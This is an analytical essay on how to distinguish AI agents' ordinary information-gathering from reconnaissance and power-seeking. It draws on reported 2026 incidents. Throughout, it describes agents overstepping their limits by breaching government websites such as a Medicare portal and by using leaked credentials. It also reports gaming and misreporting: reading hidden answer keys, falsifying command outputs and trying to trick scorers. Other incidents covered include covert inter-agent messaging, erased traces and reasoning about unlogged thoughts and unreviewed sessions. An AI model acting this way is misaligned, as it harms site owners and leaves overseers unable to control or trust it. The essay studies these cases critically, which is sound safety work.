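The password appears in four of these steps, and the agent does something different with it each time. At step 3 it only sees the password. It had permission to open the file and a good reason to, so this is still exploring, even though the agent could now do more than before. A leaflet on the British law, Cyber Choices' *Hacking It Legal*, starts its illustration of section 1 similarly, with somebody who watches a friend type in a password and remembers it. The wording of section 1 doesn't cover remembering a password, because that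 doesn't cause a computer to do anything.

The agent first clearly moves from exploring to reconnaissance at step 7, when it notes the password. The copy doesn't help with the current repair, since the password is already in the running record. Its main use is to give later episodes access that nobody has granted them. The agent might have wanted to warn the owners that their password was exposed, but it only needed to note the file's name to do that.

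At step 8, the agent checks whether the password still works by using it to enter a system that had just denied it access. Some people might regard this as harmless because the agent reads no customer data and changes nothing, but on the wording of the British Act, a person who did this knowingly would already have met the conditions for the offence. The US provision also requires the person to obtain information, so it fits step 9 more clearly.

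The verdict on step 8 depends heavily on the owners' document and the database's refusal. Companies put passwords in settings files so that their software can use them, and a programmer who runs the software may connect to a database without thinking about it. If the owners had written nothing and the database had not refused the agent, people would also dispute whether the agent stayed within its scope at step 8.

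At step 9 the agent uses the password to take what it was looking for. This step raises its score the most and is the easiest to recognise as a breach. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found real agents that had used exposed passwords to enter online services. A developer who penalises only step 9 would leave the agent free to collect passwords and find out which ones work.

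### Which tests depend on intent?

One objection to any such line is that it depends on intent. MITRE's tactics describe what an adversary is trying to do, and the British offence requires intent and knowledge. Calling a language model's behaviour reconnaissance may seem meaningless if the model has no intentions or nobody can find out what they are.

Most of the tests don't require a reviewer to judge what the model wanted. For the scope test, the reviewer compares the agent's action with its permissions. For the barrier test, the reviewer looks in the log for a refusal or a rule, followed by an attempt to get the same thing another way. For the reuse test, the reviewer checks whether a password or a customer's address appears in a saved file, a message or a later episode.

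A reviewer can judge relevance from the task, without knowing the agent's intent, by asking whether the result could have changed what a competent agent would do. Developers can also investigate relevance by experiment, which is rarely possible with a human suspect. They can restart the agent from a recorded step, change the contents of the file it is about to open, and see whether its work on the task changes.

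Van Buren's search passed the gates test, but a reviewer could have objected to it without judging his motive, because the result couldn't affect any police work he had been assigned. A reviewer can use relevance in the same way to catch misuse by an agent with broad permissions.

Concealment is the hardest test to state without mentioning intent, because concealing something usually means hiding it on purpose. A reviewer can more simply check whether the agent's report omits an action that its supervisors would need to know about, though this will sometimes catch an agent that was only being brief. In other cases the agent's text is more explicit. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes copies of one OpenAI model that, during training, wrote working summaries containing instructions to hide mistakes from the user.

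A reviewer can use a similar substitute for the knowledge that the British Act requires, by checking whether the owners' document and the database's refusal were in the agent's running record before it logged in. If they were, the agent had the information it needed to stop, whether or not it "knew" in the sense a court would require.

Leaving out intent does have a drawback, because the same log could come from an agent that misread the refusal or from one that planned a way around it. The company should cut off access in both cases, but its developers would need to know which one happened to predict what the agent will do next time.

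## What have agents done when the information they were sent for was blocked?

Several times in 2026, AI agents looking up ordinary facts started probing websites for weaknesses when their first requests failed. The data they were looking for was mostly public, and most of the known attempts to break in seem to have failed. In the most serious case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal and opened files that weren't public.

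### From asking to probing

Much of the evidence comes from Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies how AI systems behave. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 23 September 2026) describes tens of thousands of requests that agents apparently sent through a public web security service to get around limits on their internet access. A week later, the same group added records from a web archive in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026). The two reports describe attempts to break into five sites. In the table, the number of attempts at each of the first two sites comes from Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.

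| Site and date (2026) | What the agents were looking for | Attempts to exploit a weakness | Result | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library, 25–26 May | A photograph | 7 | No sign of success | No direct link |
| Data USA, 28 May | Education statistics | 12 | No sign of success | Direct link to agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own |
| Library and Archives Canada, 28 May and 9 June | Divorce records from 1905 to 1911 | 13 | Apparently failed | Similar tactics only |
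| US Department of Education, 17 June | School statistics | 1 clear attempt | Failed | Probable, but OpenAI was still investigating |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, 20–21 June | Pharmaceutical data | A few | Attempts failed, but the agents got a public file another way | Direct link to the same confirmed agents |

The agents first sent normal requests to the New Mexico, Data USA and Australian institute sites, and probed them only after getting errors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website*. The institute's firewall blocked both the normal requests and the attempts to exploit a weakness. The agents then fetched the file from a pre-production server, where an organisation tests changes to its site before releasing them. The file was public, but the agents got past the controls that keep bots out.

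The earliest clear case dates from 6 March, when an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. Cable and colleagues found that it first requested the data directly, then went through an intermediary, and finally wrote a small program to get around the obstacle. They don't count this among the attempted hacks, but it shows a middle stage between requesting data and attempting a hack. They also found cruder attempts, from November 2025, to retrieve data. They suggest that agents may have learned to escalate over one or more training runs, but add that the records don't prove this.

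The Department of Education case is unusual because the likely task is known. The data the agents requested match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well agents find obscure facts online. The question is which of four US states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. Agents made more than 200,000 requests to the department's site on 17 June, and one of them was a rudimentary attempt to get past the site's filters. In the 40 seconds before that attempt, they tried a series of odd inputs, which might have been early probing or just guesses at how the site numbered the states.

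More than 10,000 of these requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of the tagged requests fit the DeepSearchQA question. The tag is evidence that the requests came from OpenAI, but not proof, since whoever sends a request can choose its tag. The department told reporters that it had seen no effect on its services.

Cable and colleagues don't confidently attribute the attempts on the Canadian archives to OpenAI. Only 13 of the 899 requests there, or about 1.4%, were attacks. The group also found agents using aggressive methods short of hacking on many other US sites, including those of the White House, the Department of Justice and several states, sometimes against the sites' explicit rules. It found no case in these records of an agent reaching non-public information. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports that Transluce could not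 show that OpenAI's agents were behind the activity at the Navy, the Justice Department or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. In June, the agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on health spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on papers tabled in the Australian parliament in November.

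In that timeline, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. But Transluce dates the attempts it found at the institute to 20 and 21 June, after the Medicare breach. Either Transluce's records are missing an earlier attempt, or one of the accounts has the order wrong.

OpenAI described the agent's actions in an email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare. The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted anything, set up continuing access, or seen patient records, personal information or credentials.

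The test file is the hardest detail to explain as a search for information, because the agent wrote the file itself and could learn nothing about medical spending from it. The agent may have been checking that its instructions worked so that it could retrieve the figures, but it was also finding out what it could change on someone else's server.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing past evaluation and training runs. The company didn't notify Services Australia until 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach, and the agency overlooked the email for more than a day. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents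 had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Kwon said the company had found no further Australian cases.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports OpenAI as saying that the breaches happened while it was evaluating the model, whereas Mint describes a model in training. A break-in during an evaluation wouldn't normally change the model, but during training that scored only the right answer, it could make another more likely.

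### Borrowed keys

In other cases, agents used exposed login credentials to get in. OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its agents found credentials for a US Census Bureau website online and used them to get data. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* stresses that the data were public and only the method was wrong. According to Gulf News, OpenAI accepts that the agent shouldn't have used the credentials. The company also confirmed that agents had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it found no sign that they had used that agency's credentials.

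In a similar case, the business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the independent researcher Kenneth Russell DeGraff found more than 200 requests to an FBI crime statistics database in a public log on a university's website. Agents had used the log to store data. The database requires an access key, and some of the requests contained what appeared to be a working key rather than the service's test key. DeGraff reported the key to the FBI and the university without trying it. He linked these agents to the group behind OpenAI's wiki incident by matching codes, document numbers and links across sites.

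The log doesn't show how the agents got the key. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, reports that OpenAI has disclosed cases in which its models searched for leaked keys and used them. Doing this goes further than noticing a password in a file the agent had reason to open. But the agents in the FBI case wrote a working key into a page that anyone could read, which agents trying to hoard access would be unlikely to do. Their behavior looks more like indifference to whose key it was and who else might see it.

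### Wikis as shared notebooks

From mid-May, agents made more than 15,000 edits to a small German-language coding wiki, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI acknowledged the incident after Reuters reported it. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how the agents used the wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers later found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a high-school chemistry site.

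Agents posted almost 120 messages on a Polish text forum in May and June, most of them on one day, about collecting cancer statistics from the state of Iowa. Inc. Russia reports that they discussed ways to download the data and handed work over to each other, specifying who should do what next.

Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) says this behaviour "did not amount to hacking". Agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers believe the two groups were separate, because the wiki agents had permission to use the web, while the Hugging Face attackers had escaped from a closed test environment.

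Permission to use the web doesn't obviously include permission to fill a stranger's wiki with notes. In a Reuters interview quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, DeGraff suggested why the agents did it. "If these models were told only to read, they've got to get clever" about leaving information behind, he said. If he is right, the agents had learned something useful but had no approved place to put it. The wiki then gave them a memory that other agents could use, which they hadn't had before.

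### Fifty-five more websites

On 1 October, the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 websites between March and September. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) lists among them the FBI's crime data site, the CDC, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Most of the data were public.

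Asymmetric found that, besides searching, agents had tried to find exposed configuration files, created accounts, reached test versions of live websites, and routed requests and results through other organisations' services. The company said these methods let the agents "gain full web access despite the constraints of their sandbox". A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach.

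Asymmetric also claimed that agents erased records of what they had done or made them inaccessible. Its co-founder Pippa Thompson said the agents may have been deliberately covering their tracks. But the company couldn't establish whether they meant to hide anything or were working around the constraints of a test, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government websites*. OpenAI replied that most of the activity involved "routine research tasks".

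Asymmetric's findings deserve less weight than Transluce's. They came from a 48-hour investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites*, and Smalley wrote at the time that no outside experts had confirmed them. Transluce released the data behind its claims so others could check them. The two investigations agree on several targets and methods, but this isn't fully independent confirmation because they drew partly on the same public records.

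Agents also allegedly scanned a United Nations data hub more than 16,000 times in three months. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, says their behaviour grew more intense.

### Agents from other developers

Agents from more than one company have behaved this way. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried to get into or interfere with US federal, state and local government websites. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* gives two examples involving Claude Mythos 5 and an ordinary research task.

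In one case, the model had to work out where a photograph was taken. It tried to check its guesses on a government property map but couldn't click on web pages as a person could, so it found access tokens and sent requests straight to the map's server. In the other case, the model needed data for a statistics task from a state agency that charges visitors a fee. It asked the agency's website for an access token that let it avoid paying.

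The two obstacles were different. Visitors could view the map, but the model's own tools couldn't load it. The fee was a condition the agency had set for access to its data. A sensible human assistant would look for another way to load the map but wouldn't dodge the fee. The model looked for another way to get the data in both cases, as one would expect if training rewarded getting past obstacles without teaching the model which ones to respect.

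There is less evidence about other developers. In October, a volunteer post in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* described models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families trying to get past bot checks during benchmark runs, including attempts to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency. The post didn't establish that any of them succeeded. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in the same month, agents in an outside company's alignment evaluation probed the institute's website and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data. Evaluators sometimes build temptations into such tests, so this case is weaker evidence of what agents do on ordinary research tasks.

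### Two cases under three tests

The agents sought similar information from the Australian health institute and the Medicare portal but went much further with the portal, which makes the two cases useful to compare. Three of the five tests for telling exploration from reconnaissance apply here: scope, barriers and concealment.

At the institute, looking up public data on medicines was within scope, assuming the agents had the same permission to use the web as the rest of their group. Trying to exploit a weakness was out of scope, since OpenAI's own rules for its models require explicit authorization for any hacking. Reasonable people could disagree about fetching the file from the test server. The file was public and the server was reachable, but it wasn't the route the institute had offered to visitors. The answer is clearer under the barrier test, because the firewall blocked the agents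 and they kept looking for another way to get the same file.

In the institute case, it is unclear whether the agents were trying to hide their activity. They sent their requests through a service that published them, which would be a strange choice if they were. But Help Net Security reports that on 14 June agents created a disposable email address and tried to register an account with that service, and requests made through an account can be private. They may have wanted the account for its other features.

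The Medicare agent failed the scope test by a wide margin. Research on medical spending covers published statistics but not a server's internal settings, and certainly not creating files. The agent also failed the barrier test, even though no login page blocked it, because the portal existed to give visitors reports and the agent made it carry out instructions that its owners had never offered to accept.

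Whether the Medicare agent concealed anything depends on what it told OpenAI when it finished. OpenAI didn't notice the breach until almost two months later, but an agent can go unnoticed without hiding anything if nobody reads its logs.

### Did the agents want the answer or the access?

There is a good case that the agents were only trying to get the answer. They usually made ordinary requests first, probed for a way around the block only when those failed, and sought information relevant to the task. Most of that information was public. Agents that valued access for its own sake would probably have sought more than cancer statistics and old divorce records. In the Medicare case, an agent did gain access, but OpenAI found no sign that it tried to keep it.

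The restrictions may also have made the agents' behaviour look stranger than it was. According to The Indian Express, Asymmetric's report suggests that limits on web access prompted the agents to find increasingly elaborate ways around them. An agent may send a request through three intermediaries only because it can't open the page directly.

The agents' actions can also be read as power-seeking because of what they acquired along the way. Unlike a photograph, which is useful for one question, a working key, a new account or a way around a sandbox can help with many. Agents also passed methods and unfinished work to each other. Under the broad definition of power-seeking, acting to gain such general abilities counts even if the agent wants them only for its current task.

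An agent that cares only about the answer should stop once it finds it and give up any access it gained, whereas an agent that values access itself should keep its keys and accounts for unrelated tasks or go on probing. The Medicare case slightly favours the first prediction. The shared notes are harder to classify, because the agents kept information beyond a single episode but seem to have used it mostly for the same kinds of task.

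So the public record is consistent with agents that pursued answers and treated access as a means of getting them. That is milder than an AI system gathering power for a plan of its own, but it goes beyond gathering context. The Medicare agent took partial control of a server, though it could have done so without caring about control itself.

### What the public record leaves out

Nobody outside the companies knows how often agents met a blocked page and gave up. Investigators searched for traces of misconduct, and an agent that stops at the first refusal leaves only one failed request, which nobody has a reason to notice. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs, and by 6 October the company had notified more than 100 organisations. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens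 AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Dividing the 80 incidents by the billions of runs would give a misleadingly small rate, because a single incident can involve thousands of agents and most of the runs may never have reached a restricted page. It would be more useful to compare the share of blocked agents that stopped or reported the problem with the share that tried to get in.

The prompts are mostly missing too. Persistence would be less surprising if an agent had been told to keep trying until it found the answer, and more worrying if it had been told to respect access limits. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a review of 59 public incidents up to September 2026 by Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such agents. The review found that 92% of the core details of the agents' setup, such as the model version and system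 prompt, were not fully disclosed, and that only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the cause.

The public also depends on companies to reveal what they find. OpenAI chose not to publicise the wiki incident because it considered the incident similar to others it had already shared. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Reuters' report that people inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted widening the investigation. He also quotes OpenAI's denial that its legal team had discouraged it. Transluce has since signed an agreement to assess OpenAI's models with access to the company's internal systems. This should let Transluce see more than it could from public logs, but the main outside source on these incidents now works with the company it investigated.

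## Does it matter what the information is about?

Suppose an agent fixing a company's billing software opens three files in the project folder. The first is a table of tax rates. The second is the script that scores the agent's work, which lists the five invoices it will check. The third is a memo showing which of the agent's sessions the security team will review. The agent opens all three with the same command and needs the same skill to understand them.

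The table is about the task and helps only with tax work. The script is about how the company scores the task, and it can help the agent get a high score even for bad work. The memo is about the people and systems that oversee the agent. It would help the agent do anything the security team might otherwise stop, whatever the agent's goal, so it comes closest to giving the agent power.

### Answers left in the repository

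Developers use SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from public software projects, to test coding agents. The agent gets a copy of the project from before the bug was fixed, and hidden tests check its repair. In September 2025, users reported that some copies still contained the project's later history, including the fix, and that agents had looked up the fix there. Members of the SWE-bench team said in an online discussion that this had happened in a tiny fraction of runs, mainly with recent models, and that they had closed the loophole. But they had made only a quick search and had no automatic way to check older runs.

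Jain found much higher rates in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for the coding company Cursor. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its "max" setting, on the related benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The agent copied the fix almost word for word from the public web in 57% of the attempts and took it from the project's later history in 9%. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

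Jain then removed the history and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell by less than one percentage point.

These figures suggest that Opus 4.8 often looked up answers it could have worked out. If 63% of its successes came from retrieving the fix, those successes make up about 55% of all the tasks, yet closing off access lowered its score by only 14 points. So it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix. Looking up the answer may have been quicker, and a reward based on outcomes gives the same credit for both methods.

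Jain calls this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Other developers agree. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* lists searching the project's history first among the reward hacks the company encountered. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, warns that training on copies that still contain the fix can reward a model for looking at it. The Xiaomi team tracked this behaviour in a training experiment by counting certain commands, including one that lists a project's whole history.

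*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) classifies the same command as honest work, because programmers use it routinely and may come across later changes without looking for them. Xiaomi's count could therefore include some innocent reading.

Gui tested whether agents would look for the fix even when it wasn't there. He gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, with three attempts at each. He had removed the later history, blocked the network and prevented the agents from changing any files. Nearly every model still tried to find the fix. The agents typically made an honest attempt first, then searched for later changes when they got stuck. If that failed, they looked in the version-control system's raw storage, and then across the whole machine for a newer copy of the software or the hidden tests. Some also probed the limits of the sandbox.

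The subject of the search changed as it went on, from the task (the fix) to scoring (the hidden tests) to the systems that contain the agent (the limits of the sandbox). Gui considers the search outside the repository the most serious, since an engineer would have the least reason to look there. He adds that on a programmer's own computer, the same search would reach other projects and credentials.

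Gui's results probably don't tell us much about ordinary tasks, because he chose tasks hard enough to trigger this behaviour and found few attempts on easy ones. Some of the commands he classes as most serious can also be innocent. For example, an agent repairing a software package for Arch Linux, one of his tasks, would have good reason to check which packages were installed. Gui believes that models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. This fits Xiaomi's warning, but his experiment can't confirm that explanation because he tested only finished models.

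Reading the later history is acceptable in some settings. A programmer who finds that a colleague has already fixed the bug on another branch should normally use that fix. Doing the same on SWE-bench is cheating because the benchmark is meant to measure whether the agent can repair the bug itself. Jain similarly says that broad access is a problem when it changes what the score means. Somebody may have to tell the agent what the score is for.

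### Recognising the test

BrowseComp is a benchmark in which agents search the web for hard-to-find facts. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 worked out during the test that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark, and decrypted the answer key.

Anthropic treated such answers as invalid, though it used the milder term "unintended solutions". In a correction to its system card for Opus 4.6, it reported three from the model working alone that its original checks had missed. It marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It found 11 more when several copies of the model worked together. After Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, the model still answered eight correctly.

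The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nine additional unintended solutions when working alone, and Anthropic lowered its score from 74.72% to 74.01%. With several copies working together, it got five of 11 questions right the second time. These counts include unintended solutions of every kind, so they don't show how often either model recognised the test.

Recognising a test can help an agent find the answer key, and it would also help an agent that behaves well only when people are checking. There is no sign that Opus 4.6 used its discovery this way, but it had learned something about the people assessing it as well as about the question.

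An agent can also find this out by accident. In one of Jain's cases, the task was to fix a bug that users of a program called jq had reported in 2019. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq already installed on the machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix. Trying to reproduce a bug is good practice, and no sensible rule would have forbidden it.

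In other cases, agents decide how to do the work based partly on how they expect it to be scored. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a coding agent that, while deciding whether to undo its changes to a test file, considered whether the grader might replace the file or run its own tests.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted to know

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a program and prove it by retrieving a piece of data called a flag.

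Investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, examined the attack in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They estimated that about 700 agents joined it and concluded that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's own account puts more emphasis on the search for solutions.

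| | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main motive | To learn how the scorer worked | To find solutions to the tasks |
| Evidence | The reasons that agents wrote down before joining | Agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions, and had already been asking for material about the tests |
| Main weakness | AI analysts classified the reasons, and nobody checked their work carefully | Looking for material about a test doesn't show what the agent wanted from it |

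The investigators had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several motives, and the analysts found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR cautions that the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's record for clues about the scorer.

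The agents' circumstances support METR's reading more strongly than these counts do. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood Research, that within four hours agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the weakness. Many were also confident that their tasks were impossible to solve properly. But they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. From their point of view, they already had the answer and needed to know how to get it accepted.

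Some evidence also supports OpenAI's emphasis. In its first public account, OpenAI wrote that the models had inferred Hugging Face might host solutions and had looked for secret information to cheat with. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's statement that the only customer assets the agents accessed were solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, stored in five datasets. But an agent looking for clues about the scorer might have opened the same datasets. The statement also covers only customers' assets, and OpenAI says the agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

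Part of the disagreement may be about timing. OpenAI describes agents asking for test material on 8 July, three days before the agents in METR's sample joined the attack. METR found that the agents' early messages to each other were mostly about valid solutions, but by 10 July most were about ways to trick the scorer. The agents may have searched for solutions first, then focused more on the scorer as they gave up on solving their tasks.

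METR's account deserves more weight on motive because it draws on the reasons individual agents gave. It isn't fully independent, since OpenAI supplied the records and could redact the published report. An agent's written reasoning also may not reveal everything that influenced the agent.

Neither account describes the attack as a bid for power for its own sake, but the analysts found that 66 of the 100 agents were interested in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. According to METR, agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting to share. An agent looking for whatever might be useful is closer to seeking power than one looking for the answer to a particular question.

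According to both accounts, the agents were mainly trying to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers, and Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This is evidence against the view that their interest in the scorer was a plan to escape human control.

### Should an agent know how it will be judged?

It may seem unfair to object when an agent finds out how it will be scored, since employees usually do better work when they know what their managers expect. An agent that reads a project's visible tests learns what the company means by "fixed". Developers also state some criteria directly. For instance, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research institute's prompt tells models not to modify the tests.

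Agents can also get too little guidance. Three people reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark, but Epoch AI still accepts that some tasks may be ambiguous. If a bug report doesn't say whether to round tax up or down, a conscientious agent has reason to wonder which the tests expect. The best remedy is for the agent to ask, or to state its assumption.

This defence doesn't fit the ExploitGym agents, because OpenAI had already told them the criterion. They had to use only the specified weakness, and would fail if they used another approach. They were trying to learn how the scorer would enforce this rule. They had guessed from the benchmark's published paper that it would check the record of their actions. METR understands that OpenAI never set up this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag they had already worked out. Learning this would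 have helped an agent a great deal, but only if it was willing to cheat.

This suggests judging information about scoring by how useful it would be to an agent that intends to do the task as instructed. Such an agent needs to know the rule and may need to know how to round the tax, but it has no use for knowing that nobody will check.

Some criteria have to stay hidden for the score to mean anything. Suppose the billing software handles 100 kinds of invoice, and the scoring script checks five of them, chosen at random. If an agent gets only 60 kinds right and doesn't know which five the script will check, its chance of passing all five is about 7%:

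(60/100) × (59/99) × (58/98) × (57/97) × (56/96) ≈ 0.07

If the agent knows which five will be checked, it can get those right, ignore the other 95 and be certain to pass. For an agent that cares only about the score, this information is far more useful than any tax table. The company gains nothing from the higher score, and no longer knows whether its software works. Employees face hidden checks too. An accountant knows the rules for expenses but normally doesn't know which receipts the auditor will examine.

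Learning about the judge is also different from tampering with it, just as an employee may learn a manager's priorities but shouldn't alter the performance review. An agent that has read the scoring script knows what to aim for, but one that rewrites the script can decide its own score. By Everitt and colleagues' test, an agent that can edit the script may have an incentive to control it.

The ExploitGym agents had begun to move from learning to acting. Greenblatt says the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked "in order to trick or tamper with it". METR found that agents had deliberately falsified some of the results of their commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 records. These were small tests that investigators could easily spot, and METR saw no agent use the method to pass a task. But the agents were looking for a way to fool the scorer on every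 task. That counts as power-seeking under the broad definition, although it would have given them power over a score rather than over people.

### Knowing about the overseers

Suppose the security team reviews a random half of the agent's sessions and would stop anything forbidden it saw. An agent that wants to do something forbidden and doesn't know which sessions the team will review has a 50% chance of succeeding. If it has read the memo, it can wait for a session that nobody will review and succeed every time.

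The same is true for any forbidden goal the agent can finish in one session, such as copying customer data or renting servers without permission. Reading the memo also weakens the security team, whose chance of stopping the agent falls from 50% to zero even though the agent hasn't changed anything. The team's position depends on the agent not knowing what the memo says, just as the supplier's depends on the agent not seeing its private notes on its lowest price.

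Some facts about overseers are harmless and even necessary. An agent has to know who can approve a request before it can ask for permission. It may also be less likely to break a rule if it knows that people review its work. An agent that intends to follow its instructions can use an approver's name, but it has no use for a list of unreviewed sessions. A company can tell the agent that the company reviews some sessions without saying which ones, and keep the list where the agent can't read it.

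The line between scoring and oversight is less clear when the same kind of system does both. The ExploitGym agents expected a language model to read the record of their actions and decide whether they had cheated. Developers also use language models to monitor agents for dangerous behaviour. While considering how to mislead the scorer, one ExploitGym agent reasoned about which parts of its work the scorer could see and wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The agent was reasoning about its score, but the same information would be useful to an agent trying to avoid a safety monitor.

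## Does training strengthen one disposition or two?

If the same disposition leads an agent to gather context and to seek power, training it to read more should also make it probe outside its scope more often and acquire more access. If these behaviors come from two dispositions, developers should be able to strengthen or weaken either one without changing the other.

A mixture of ordinary and broken billing tasks rewards both reading permitted files and using somebody else's password, so both behaviours would become more common during training even if the model had learned them as unrelated habits. The one-disposition and two-disposition hypotheses predict different results only when training rewards or punishes one behaviour and leaves the other alone.

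### What OpenAI saw during training

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI searched the written reasoning from past training runs of the models involved for signs of misbehaviour. It published the results in a technical report in August. The models had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, the rate of out-of-scope probing rose over the part of training that OpenAI charted.

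The models probed most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says it can't easily ensure that every problem has an intended solution at the scale of its training. On 8 May, for example, it unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive without internet access. The agent reasoned about the problem at length, then tried and failed to get online through an internal server that supplied software packages.

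In another training task, an agent had to publish a post on a test social media site and make it show a particular "updated" time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment broadly and found that its browser had administrator privileges. It used these to give itself full administrator rights, then changed the time. OpenAI says that the model received a positive reward in cases like this, which can reinforce the behaviour. Such a success can weigh heavily in training because few other attempts in its group succeed.

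This episode shows how one habit could form, since the agent received a single reward for finding the privileges by looking around and then taking control. But it could equally reflect two dispositions. Thousands of ordinary tasks may have already taught the agent to look around, while a few broken ones separately taught it to take what it found.

In a third case, the agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It began by sending inputs to a hidden copy and comparing the outputs, which the task allowed. It then found a flaw that let it write files where the original was stored. It used the flaw to reach the program, copied it into its answer and earned a positive reward.

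OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through a special collaboration tool. In rare cases, when the tool was switched off, agents improvised their own channels, for example by hiding messages in web addresses. OpenAI believes that this began as a generalisation from training with the tool. If so, rewarding an approved skill strengthened an unapproved version of it, as the one-disposition hypothesis would predict for reading and probing. But this is OpenAI's interpretation, and it doesn't rest on a comparison of models trained with and without the tool. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, while more serious forms, such as sharing data that the agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

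The report's main omission is a measure of permitted reading. OpenAI doesn't show whether agents also read more task files as they probed more, so its chart can't distinguish the hypotheses. The closest evidence it offers is that cheating rose over the same training runs, mostly through agents looking up answers on public websites or in version history. These lookups are a form of information gathering that OpenAI didn't want.

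### Stuck agents and different setups

OpenAI's evaluation data show when agents went out of bounds. ExploitGym, the benchmark the agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face, has 898 tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

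(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

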